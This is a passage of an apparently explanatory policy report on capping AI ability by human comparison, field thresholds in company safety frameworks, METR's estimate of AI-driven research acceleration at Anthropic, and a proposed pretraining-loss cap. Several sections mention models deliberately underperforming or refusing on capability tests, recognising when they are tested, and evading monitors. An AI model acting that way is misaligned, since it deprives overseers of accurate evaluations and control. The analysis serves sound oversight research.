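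In this model, a team can be more competent than any of its members because a low score in one field lowers a worker's overall competence. Competence is the harmonic mean of the scores, which for two fields is 2 ÷ (1/a + 1/b). In the paper's example, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers have the reverse. Each has a competence of 1.8 alone, but a team with equal numbers of both averages 5 in each field and has a competence of 5. An AI that scored 3 in both fields would have a competence of 3, so a cap set at the level of one worker would forbid it, even though a coder and a writer together would be more competent.

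Suppose one person scores 10 at coding and 2 at writing, another scores 2 and 10, and an AI scores 7 at both. If a share s of a team scores like the first person and the rest like the second, the team averages 2 + 8s at coding and 10 − 8s at writing. These averages always add up to 12, so the hull is a straight line from (10, 2) to (2, 10). The AI's scores add up to 14, so it lies outside the hull, and no mix of these people can match it in both fields.

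But the AI doesn't beat either person in both fields, because the first codes better than it does and the second writes better. It beats a team's average in both fields only if between 37.5% and 62.5% of the members are like the first person. Its competence is 7, compared with 3.3 for each person alone and 6 for an evenly mixed team.

Imas and colleagues call an AI superintelligent if it dominates the hull, meaning it beats every possible team average in every field. The highest average in a field belongs to a team made up only of that field's best performers, so the AI must score above 10 in both fields. This amounts to the old requirement that it beat every person at everything, which the AI at (7, 7) does not meet.

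The AI at (7, 7) is not "minimal AGI" either if the term means an AI inside the hull, as it does in one part of the paper. In another part, the term means an AI that at least matches the average competence of people working alone but does not beat the best person at every task. The AI at (7, 7) would qualify under that definition if it were about as good as people at coordinating with others. A statute that used the term would have to specify which definition applied.

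A regulator could use the hull in other ways. It could forbid any AI that no team average can match, or any AI that beats an evenly mixed team in both fields:

| AI's scores | Ban if it dominates the hull | Ban if no team average matches it in both fields | Ban if it beats the mixed team (6, 6) in both fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| (7, 7) | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
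| (12, 0) | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| (12, 5) | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| (11, 11) | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The second rule bans the broad system at (7, 7), which a limit on the best score in each field would allow. But it also bans the specialist at (12, 0), so it would ban chess programs. The third rule allows the specialist and bans the broad system, but a developer could get around it by building a system at (12, 5), which codes better than anyone and writes slightly worse than the team average.

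Averages also understate a team's ability when the quality of a single piece of work matters. If a manager gives the coding to the coder and the writing to the writer, the pair produces work that scores 10 in both fields. Genewein and colleagues account for this by counting a group's best result. By their standard, the AI at (7, 7) is worse than the pair at both tasks, but in the model by Imas and colleagues it is better than the evenly mixed team at both.

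In their model, coordination is also a capability, and a superintelligence has to exceed people at it too. They cite research in which teams of language-model agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, depending on the workflow, partly because the agents lost information when handing over work. An AI that outperformed everyone at every task but coordinated badly with its own copies would be "supercompetent" in their terms, and a ban on superintelligence as they define it would not cover it.

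## Expert-level thresholds set field by field

The main alternative to a single ceiling is a separate limit for each field in which high ability is dangerous, with no limit elsewhere. The largest AI companies already list such fields in their safety frameworks, which are voluntary policies for managing catastrophic risks. For each field, a framework describes a level of ability and what the developer should do once a model reaches it, such as filtering users' requests or guarding the model against theft. These thresholds are not caps, because a model that reaches one is still legal. But a legislature that wanted to cap AI ability in particular fields would probably start from their wording.

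### How three companies word their thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July 2026. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework from September 2025. In shortened form, their main thresholds for biology, cyberattack and AI research are:

| Field | Company | What crosses the threshold | People in the wording |
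|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Anthropic, first | Significant help with weapons of a known kind | People with basic technical backgrounds |
| Biology | Anthropic, second | Replacing the scarce expertise needed for new weapons | World-leading specialists |
| Biology | OpenAI, "High" | Meaningful help with known threats | Novices with some relevant training |
| Biology | OpenAI, "Critical" | Enabling a highly dangerous new threat, or doing all the work without people | Experts, or none |
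| Biology | Google DeepMind | Help that adds to expected harm on a severe scale | Actors with low to medium resources |
| Cyberattack | Anthropic | No threshold in its table | None |
| Cyberattack | OpenAI, "High" | Automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finding and exploiting useful flaws | None |
| Cyberattack | Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks that adds to expected harm on a severe scale | None |
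| AI research | Anthropic | Replacing all its research staff, or doubling the pace of progress | Its own researchers, or none |
| AI research | OpenAI, "High" | The effect of giving every researcher a very good assistant | Mid-career research engineers |
| AI research | Google DeepMind | Progress well above historical rates, or automating any of its AI research teams | None, or its own teams |

Most of the people in the biology rows are users the model might help, so a model can cross a threshold without outperforming anyone. Suppose novices complete a difficult laboratory procedure 5% of the time with a search engine and 30% of the time with a model, while experts succeed 60% of the time. A regulator could well call that sixfold improvement significant help, yet a cap at expert level would permit the model. Conversely, a model could answer questions better than any expert and still be little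 use to novices if they lack hands-on practice.

Anthropic's second biology threshold comes closest to a human-level cap. It concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. A model meets the threshold if it could do for that team what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world. Anthropic compares this with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so that the bar doesn't rise as AI tools spread. OpenAI likewise measures help to novices against the tools of 2021.

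OpenAI's cyberattack threshold depends on how well people defend their systems. If companies patched their software faster, a model could drop back below the threshold without changing.

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes three main methods developers use to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold. The least demanding compares a new model with an older one that the developer already considers safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the developer may stop there. Another method tests the model for a bottleneck skill, which experts think novices lack and would need to cause serious harm. The most demanding simulates a large part of a threat, for example by having novices do a safe version of the work with and without the model and measuring the difference.

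Low scores are hard to interpret under any of these methods because a model may refuse to answer or deliberately underperform. The Frontier Model Forum lists checking for both as good practice. A developer would have less reason to check under a cap, since a refusal looks like inability and would keep the model legal.

### Comparisons with experts in biology, cyberattack and persuasion

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting, Medeiros and colleagues published in April 2025, has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. A test-taker has to mark every correct statement in a list and no incorrect ones. Partly correct answers get no credit, so scores are low. Expert virologists, who could use the internet, averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities. OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the experts within their specialities.

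A cap at the level of the average virologist would clearly have ruled out o3. A cap at the level of the best virologist tested might have allowed it, since about 6% of those tested did at least as well as o3. The test measures a plausible bottleneck, the practical knowledge that people usually pick up in the lab, but it did not measure how novices perform with the model's help. It is therefore stronger evidence for a comparison with experts than for the novice thresholds in the frameworks. The "world-leading specialists" in Anthropic's policy are also a much smaller group than the virologists who took the test.

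The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, grades cyberattack tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience. In biology, the institute found that leading models had overtaken PhD-level experts at working out why an experiment had failed.

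The cyber results compare models with human experts less directly than they seem to. Like a time horizon, a grade based on experience describes the task, not how often a person with that experience would succeed at it. A model that completes some expert tasks may still be well below an expert who completes most of them. The figures are also a year old, and models have improved a great deal since.

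Persuasion is easier to test realistically, because researchers can run the task on willing participants and measure the results. *AI Systems Out-persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. Both groups are demanding comparisons, and the donations show a change in behaviour as well as in stated opinion. A cap on persuasion at expert level would forbid the systems tested in the study.

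None of the three fields in the table covers persuasion. In April 2025 OpenAI removed it from the risks its framework tracks and said it would handle it by other means, such as its usage rules. Five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which requires a systematic and substantial effect on people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The threshold isn't defined by comparison with any human group, so beating a debate champion would not be enough to cross it.

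### A limit on the pace of AI research

A model can meet Anthropic's threshold for AI research by passing either of two tests. It passes the first if it could fully replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The word "fully" makes this a test of the model's weakest essential skill, because a model that could do everything except one essential part of the job would fail.

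The second test compares the pace of progress with an earlier pace and needs no human reference group. It has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automated research is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to even faster progress if it continued.

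Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold improvement. At double the rate, the year's improvement would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

A July 2026 revision to the threshold excluded cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown. Suppose the easy discoveries run out and progress without AI would fall to half its former rate, but AI tools double it, restoring the former rate. AI is then responsible for half the progress, but the threshold is not met because the overall rate has not risen. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admits that this has been hard to define workably.

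A limit on pace would slow the approach to superhuman ability and give people more time to prepare, but it would not specify a level at which to stop. A developer that improved its systems 80-fold every year would never reach the 81-fold threshold, yet in three years its systems would have improved 512,000-fold, compared with 729-fold at the normal rate.

The threshold also applies to a company's whole research effort, which makes it hard to say which model a regulator should forbid. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. In a document dated the previous day, which accompanied its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that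 both statements can be true, because the filing is about where the research is heading and the other document is about a single model.

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop development. In its policy, Anthropic promises security research, detailed logs of its internal AI development, and external review of its risk reports. It recommends much stronger protections for the industry as a whole but says no company can commit to them alone. It promises to delay development only if it has a clear lead over all competitors, or if all competitors at this level have strong protections and its own are weaker.

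### What METR found

METR, the evaluator behind the time-horizon measure, published an assessment five days before the filing. About two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use.

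METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times that pace. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

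A threshold of exactly 2 lies inside nearly all of these ranges, so the index is not enough to tell whether Anthropic had crossed it. METR also had other evidence, but readers cannot check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. A legal limit on pace would have the same problem, because competitors would most want to see the same evidence that best shows a company has crossed the limit.

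A regulator who saw only released models would have a poor view of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that ability had jumped once, with no lasting change of pace. That argument fails when the company's unreleased models are added to the graph.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. From the public report, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She also explained why doubling the pace takes far more than doubling researchers' output. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside computing power, so algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms in turn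 takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments does not speed up, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour:

speed-up in labour = (speed-up in algorithms)², or roughly 4 to 9

She raises this to about 10, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12. She acknowledges that her estimate depends on a very simple model of research. If the estimate is roughly right, about nine-tenths of the company's effective research labour already comes from AI, and a limit set at double the pace comes late.

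Outsiders have not always been satisfied with Anthropic's judgement about its own threshold. In February 2026, the company wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed an earlier version of the AI research threshold, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusions about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

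### Missing fields, combined skills and transfer

A list of dangerous fields protects only against the dangers its writers thought of and could measure. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that automated research in energy, robotics or weapons development could also threaten international security, but for now it evaluates only AI research, partly because that is easier to assess. The company has published nine versions of the policy since September 2023, adding a threshold for AI research in 2024, splitting it in two in 2025, and revising its wording twice since the February 2026 rewrite. Frequent revision lets a company correct mistakes quickly, but if the thresholds were set in law, a developer allowed to revise them would in effect be setting its own limit.

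Separate tests can also miss what happens when skills combine. Suppose a harmful project has five steps, all of which must succeed, and a novice has a 20% chance at each. The novice's chance of finishing is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If a model raises the chance at every step to 60%, the chance of finishing rises to 0.6⁵, or about 7.8%. Each field's test would show a threefold improvement, but the risk from the whole project would grow 243-fold. This is a strong argument for simulating whole threats, despite the expense, and for basing limits on outcomes instead of scores in single subjects.

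Transfer between fields is a harder problem. Developers who use the cheapest testing method infer a model's ability in dangerous fields from its ability in mathematics, science and general problem-solving, because the scores usually rise together. If that inference is sound, permitted improvements in general reasoning will also raise ability in the forbidden fields. A strict limit on virology would then eventually limit biology, and perhaps reasoning in general. Persuasion similarly overlaps with ordinary uses, since a good tutor or doctor also has to change people's minds.

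In cybersecurity, the permitted skill and the forbidden one can be the same. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) notes that the abilities a security team needs to find and fix a flaw also help an attacker exploit it. Anthropic limits access by putting filters on its generally available models that block most cyber work, though the underlying models can still do it. These filters can stop an ordinary user, but they offer little protection if someone steals the model, and they may not help if the model itself pursues a harmful goal.

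For that last danger, Anthropic's policy has a threshold that doesn't refer to any human group. It applies to systems that have at least a moderate capacity for independent action and deception, and that an organisation relies on heavily and gives extensive access to sensitive assets. Whether a model crosses the threshold depends partly on how an organisation uses it, so a company could bring the same model back under the threshold by removing its access.

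### Rising floors as a warning

Thresholds set field by field apply mainly to a model's strongest abilities. In their January 2026 paper on jaggedness, Morris and colleagues argue that safety frameworks should also track its weakest abilities. They expect dangerous strengths to become more likely as the weakest abilities improve, because specialised skills develop more easily in a generally competent system. Raising and evening out the weakest abilities may also let a model carry out a complex plan without the human help that a very jagged system would need.

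They warn that a jagged model, superhuman at coding or science but poor at understanding its situation, might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences. They call this the "Golem Problem", after the creature of Jewish folklore that follows orders too literally. Closing these gaps would reduce the risk of such accidents but would also increase the model's ability to act alone.

A model's dependence on people may offer little protection in AI research, because researchers at an AI company want the work to succeed and will supply whatever the model lacks. Morris and colleagues note that writing and running code is a major bottleneck in machine-learning research, and that a model good at this could speed up the research even if it had few original ideas. Progress could therefore accelerate sharply while models still couldn't fully replace the staff, which is the first of Anthropic's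 two tests.

The argument about floors is still a hypothesis. The paper offers no measurements of how floors or jaggedness relate to real harm, and it calls for research on the question. It also concedes that jaggedness may be a passing stage, in which case any protection it gives would pass too. (Its authors are Google DeepMind researchers, but they write for themselves and not for the company.)

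A rising floor would still be useful as a warning. A regulator could respond by testing the dangerous fields more often and looking for threats not yet on the list, without forbidding anything based on the floor alone. The jaggedness index would not be a sufficient warning by itself, since it falls both when weak fields improve and when strong ones get worse.

### What field limits leave legal

The best reply to these objections is that a general ceiling has far greater drawbacks. A rule that forbade AI from exceeding experts in any field would stop a system whose only superhuman skill was proving theorems, which poses no obvious danger. Field-by-field limits would leave mathematics unrestricted. They would probably allow AlphaFold too, even though it predicts protein shapes better than any scientist, because the biology thresholds depend on whether a system helps someone make a weapon.

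Restricting who can use a model can preserve its useful strengths, even in a dangerous field. In October 2026 Anthropic expanded a programme that gives vetted security professionals its most capable models with fewer filters, with three tiers of access based on their work. An earlier scheme gave its Claude Mythos models to organisations that secure the most critical software. Vetting will sometimes let in the wrong person, and the filters block some harmless programming, which Anthropic says it is trying to reduce. But defenders keep a tool as strong as the one an attacker might have. They would lose it under a ceiling that held every permitted model to the level of a human expert.

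## A proposed cap on pretraining loss

Most of the limits discussed so far need either a group of people for comparison or a list of dangerous fields. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies agree on common limits that need neither, based on how well their models predict text and on other measurements (Pachocki, 2026).

### How the measure works

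Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does this on text that it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. A tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and does the same for every other token. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities:

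log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Suppose a model gives the three tokens in a text probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 0.77. The perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.15, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens. Lower values are better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a log-perplexity of 0.

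OpenAI tests its models on a part of its own code that it keeps out of their training data. The log-perplexities below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the perplexities are calculated from them.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
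| Future models with new "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

Good prediction is equivalent to good compression. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that a model's probabilities determine how few bits a computer needs to store a text without losing anything. With the model at 0.76, a computer could store OpenAI's test code in about 23% less space than with GPT-3.5.

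### Pachocki's case for common limits

AI companies use many techniques, but Pachocki thinks most of them harness intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. Understanding what a program does, for instance, helps to predict its next line. He thinks better compression is the main source of surprising new abilities, so he expects loss to work as a measure of general intelligence no matter how much of the research AI is doing.

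Loss has also remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

Pachocki extrapolates from recent models and expects further transformative capabilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He does not know what they will be and warns that companies may not be testing for them. He also expects the main methods of checking models to work less well, and he expects models to get better at recognising when they are being tested.

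Under his proposal, companies would commit not to go past a first limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Further limits would follow. He doesn't say what the first limit should be.

Pachocki concedes four drawbacks, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list:

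- Losses are hard to compare across companies.
- A loss value does not tell a company what a model can do or which precautions it needs.
- The measure leaves out progress made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows how low loss can go. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the minimum is above zero, but nobody can say how much room is left.

### Why the weaker model would be stopped first

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool but an inadequate basis for a limit. His main objection is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

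His strongest evidence uses OpenAI's losses and Anthropic's version of the ECI, which combines many benchmark results into one number. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures. The last column shows what would have happened under a limit of 0.89.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score | Limit: no model below 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | Permitted |
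| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | Permitted |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | Permitted |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | Forbidden |

The limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, which scored 12 points higher. OpenAI had made GPT-4.5 larger, which improved its predictions. With o1 and o3, it used reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length before answering, which hardly affects loss. A limit strict enough to stop o3 would have come within about 0.002 of stopping GPT-4o too, which scored 22 points lower.

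Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound, which a cap needs.

The limit would also give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning. Kaplan expects they might pretrain smaller models and then optimise them harder, which could be less safe. Pretraining is a form of imitation because the model learns to continue mostly human-written text. A limit on loss would therefore restrict imitation but not training by reward, which is the reverse of what Cohen and Hutter recommend.

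In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a cap. He studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each model's ECI score from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the 13.3-point trend for the best models of this kind (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. After three years under the cap, models would have gained about 21 points, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

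Ivanov isn't sure that his result applies to the leading companies, especially if a cap left reinforcement learning as their only way to improve their models. They would probably put more effort into it than the companies in his data did, so the real slowdown could be smaller. He adds that even half the pace may be better than no limit, or may be the right amount of slowdown.

### The acceleration in OpenAI's data

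The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen much faster since early 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR gives a range of roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

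At the recent rate, OpenAI would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with more than two and a half years at the earlier rate. Companies may therefore have very little time to agree on a limit before they reach the range that worries Pachocki.

The capability indexes do not show a matching jump. A METR research note of 5 December suggests that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning. Models that get better at this can score higher on benchmarks while their loss barely changes. Techkoll stresses that this is a hypothesis and that METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

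The history of OpenAI's models fits this explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so most of the progress in that period came after pretraining. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models. A regulator who watched only loss would have missed that acceleration.

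The cause of the 2026 fall is also unclear. AI help with research is one possible cause. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. If this is right, the recent rate may not last. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less distinct, partly because its loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

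### Tokenizers and test texts

Companies use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's tokenizer produces more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This lowers the average loss per token without making the model any better.

Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with negative log-probabilities that add up to 1,000 for each. The first model's tokenizer divides the passage into 1,250 tokens and the second's into 1,600. Their log-perplexities are 0.80 and about 0.63, so a limit of 0.70 would permit the first model and forbid the second.

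Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the difference, and Ivanov made this kind of adjustment for his comparison. OpenAI employees told critics that adjusting for tokenizers was not hard. OpenAI's own curve may also be distorted. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that its figures may not correct for the company's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

The choice of test text is a separate problem. Smith, Richardson and Dodge (2023) helped build a benchmark that measures loss separately on 546 kinds of English text and code, because a model's loss on one kind may not predict its loss on another. OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own code, so outsiders can compare the shapes of their curves but not the levels. Recent models are trained more heavily on code, so a code test might exaggerate their progress. Ivanov's results suggest this matters little, since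 he got much the same answer with code, web pages and a mixture of other texts. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create one test set for all the leading companies.

### Raising the number on purpose

Under a cap, a developer benefits from a high loss. Larsen and colleagues describe a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that occurs in the test.

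A less blatant version would also work. Suppose a model has a log-perplexity of 0.70, and its developer trains it to give a probability of one in a billion to a symbol that makes up 1% of the test text. Each appearance of the symbol then contributes 20.7 to the sum. This raises the model's log-perplexity to about 0.90, close to GPT-4's, but the model might remain almost as useful.

Auditors could catch this by reading the training code and data, or by briefly training the model to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. But some cases would be hard to judge, because a company might have good technical reasons to predict several tokens at once, use an unusual tokenizer, or train on data that happens to worsen its loss. Kaplan also objects that companies can change the measured loss through their training set-up or the format of the test. Davidmanheim agrees that a developer could sabotage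 its own score, but thinks most other plausible measures would be even easier to game.

### What the AI Futures Project prefers

Larsen and colleagues work at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. They considered a simple version of the proposal, in which companies would not train any model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They concluded that it would help but that other designs would be better.

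Their biggest worry is that research would continue during the pause. Suppose companies stop at 0.76 for a year but keep finding improvements at the recent rate of 0.156 a year. When the limit ends, a company could train a model at about 0.60, skipping the 0.68 to 0.70 range without anyone having tested a model there. Someone could also steal or leak the unused discoveries in the meantime, which would help developers who had never agreed to the limit.

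They also think that existing pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training. Such a system could help build smarter systems within the limit. They would therefore favour the rule much more if it also restricted research into better training methods. They want a reasonable third party to apply the rule, since Pachocki does not say who would.

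The alternatives have similar problems. A company that moves computing power away from research on capabilities can quickly move it back. A deployment lag, which makes a company wait before using a new model, leaves it with a model that is ready to use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a lag under which companies would not use their most advanced new models for AI research until a set number of days after training. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, prefers caps on computing power, with deployment lags as his second choice. He considers restrictions on creating overly capable models a fundamentally bad way to slow progress.

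Larsen and colleagues still support the limit, because an incomplete standard can be improved. They expect auditors to notice serious cheating, and argue that a delay is worthwhile unless faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good. Their case is persuasive for a temporary limit, but it weakens the longer companies have to adapt.

### Where people fall on the scale

Loss ranks models on a single scale without anyone choosing a reference group, but nobody can say where any human ability falls on that scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss values. OpenAI learned that groundbreaking mathematics began at a loss of about 0.76 only by building the model and seeing the results.

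Even in hindsight, 0.76 is not the loss at which a model matches a mathematician, because OpenAI's model was also trained after pretraining. Another model with the same loss but less of that later training might be much worse at mathematics. A loss of 0.76 would not mark human level in general either. In 2026 the best models still read clocks less accurately than ordinary people, so a model with a given loss can be far above human level at some tasks and below it at others.

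Researchers could calculate a human log-perplexity by asking programmers for next-token probabilities on OpenAI's code, but this would not help much. Programmers don't normally practise this kind of prediction, and they don't need exact probabilities for each symbol to write a working program. A model could predict code better than they do and still be worse at their job.

A regulator could instead try to link training to particular tests. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple formula could predict accuracy on several popular benchmarks from the size of the training budget, as long as the ratio of training text to model size stayed the same. A regulator could use such a formula to estimate when a model would pass a human baseline. The regulator would first have to choose the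 benchmark and the people to compare the model with, though, and a different training method could make the forecast wrong.

### The measures Kaplan would add

Kaplan supports sharing loss data but wants companies to track three other things:

- overall capability after all training, using a number such as the ECI
- whether models can evade the systems that monitor them
- how much AI is speeding up AI research, which Anthropic's own safety policy also covers

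He also wants outside auditors to work within AI companies and check the results for models the public can't use. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that he calls his evidence preliminary and circumstantial.

A capability index would fix the error with GPT-4.5 and o3. A limit of 145 on Anthropic's index would have stopped o3, which scored 149, and permitted GPT-4.5, which scored 137. But an index requires a list of tasks, and most of Anthropic's are internal benchmarks that outsiders cannot inspect. The company adapted Epoch AI's method and applied it to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Its scores are not directly comparable with the public ECI, so the Policy Lab's positions for average people, experts and top performers do not apply to it. Placing people on Anthropic's index would require choosing whom to test and collecting their results on its internal tests.

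A cap that uses both loss and the index needs a rule for combining them. Suppose the limits are 0.89 for loss and 145 for the index. If breaking either limit is enough to forbid a model, GPT-4.5 and o3 are both forbidden. If a model must break both to be forbidden, all four OpenAI models in Kaplan's comparison are permitted. Pachocki's phrase "perplexity and other measurements" is compatible with either rule.

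Testing whether a model can evade its monitors comes closest to the original purpose of a human-level cap, which is to keep AI within the range that people can supervise. A system far better than any mathematician could pass as long as its overseers could see what it was doing, while one that was mediocre at mathematics but good at hiding its actions would fail. A company could also make a failing model pass by improving the monitors. The test relies on the model behaving the same way as it does in use, which becomes less certain if Pachocki is right that future models will be better at recognising tests.
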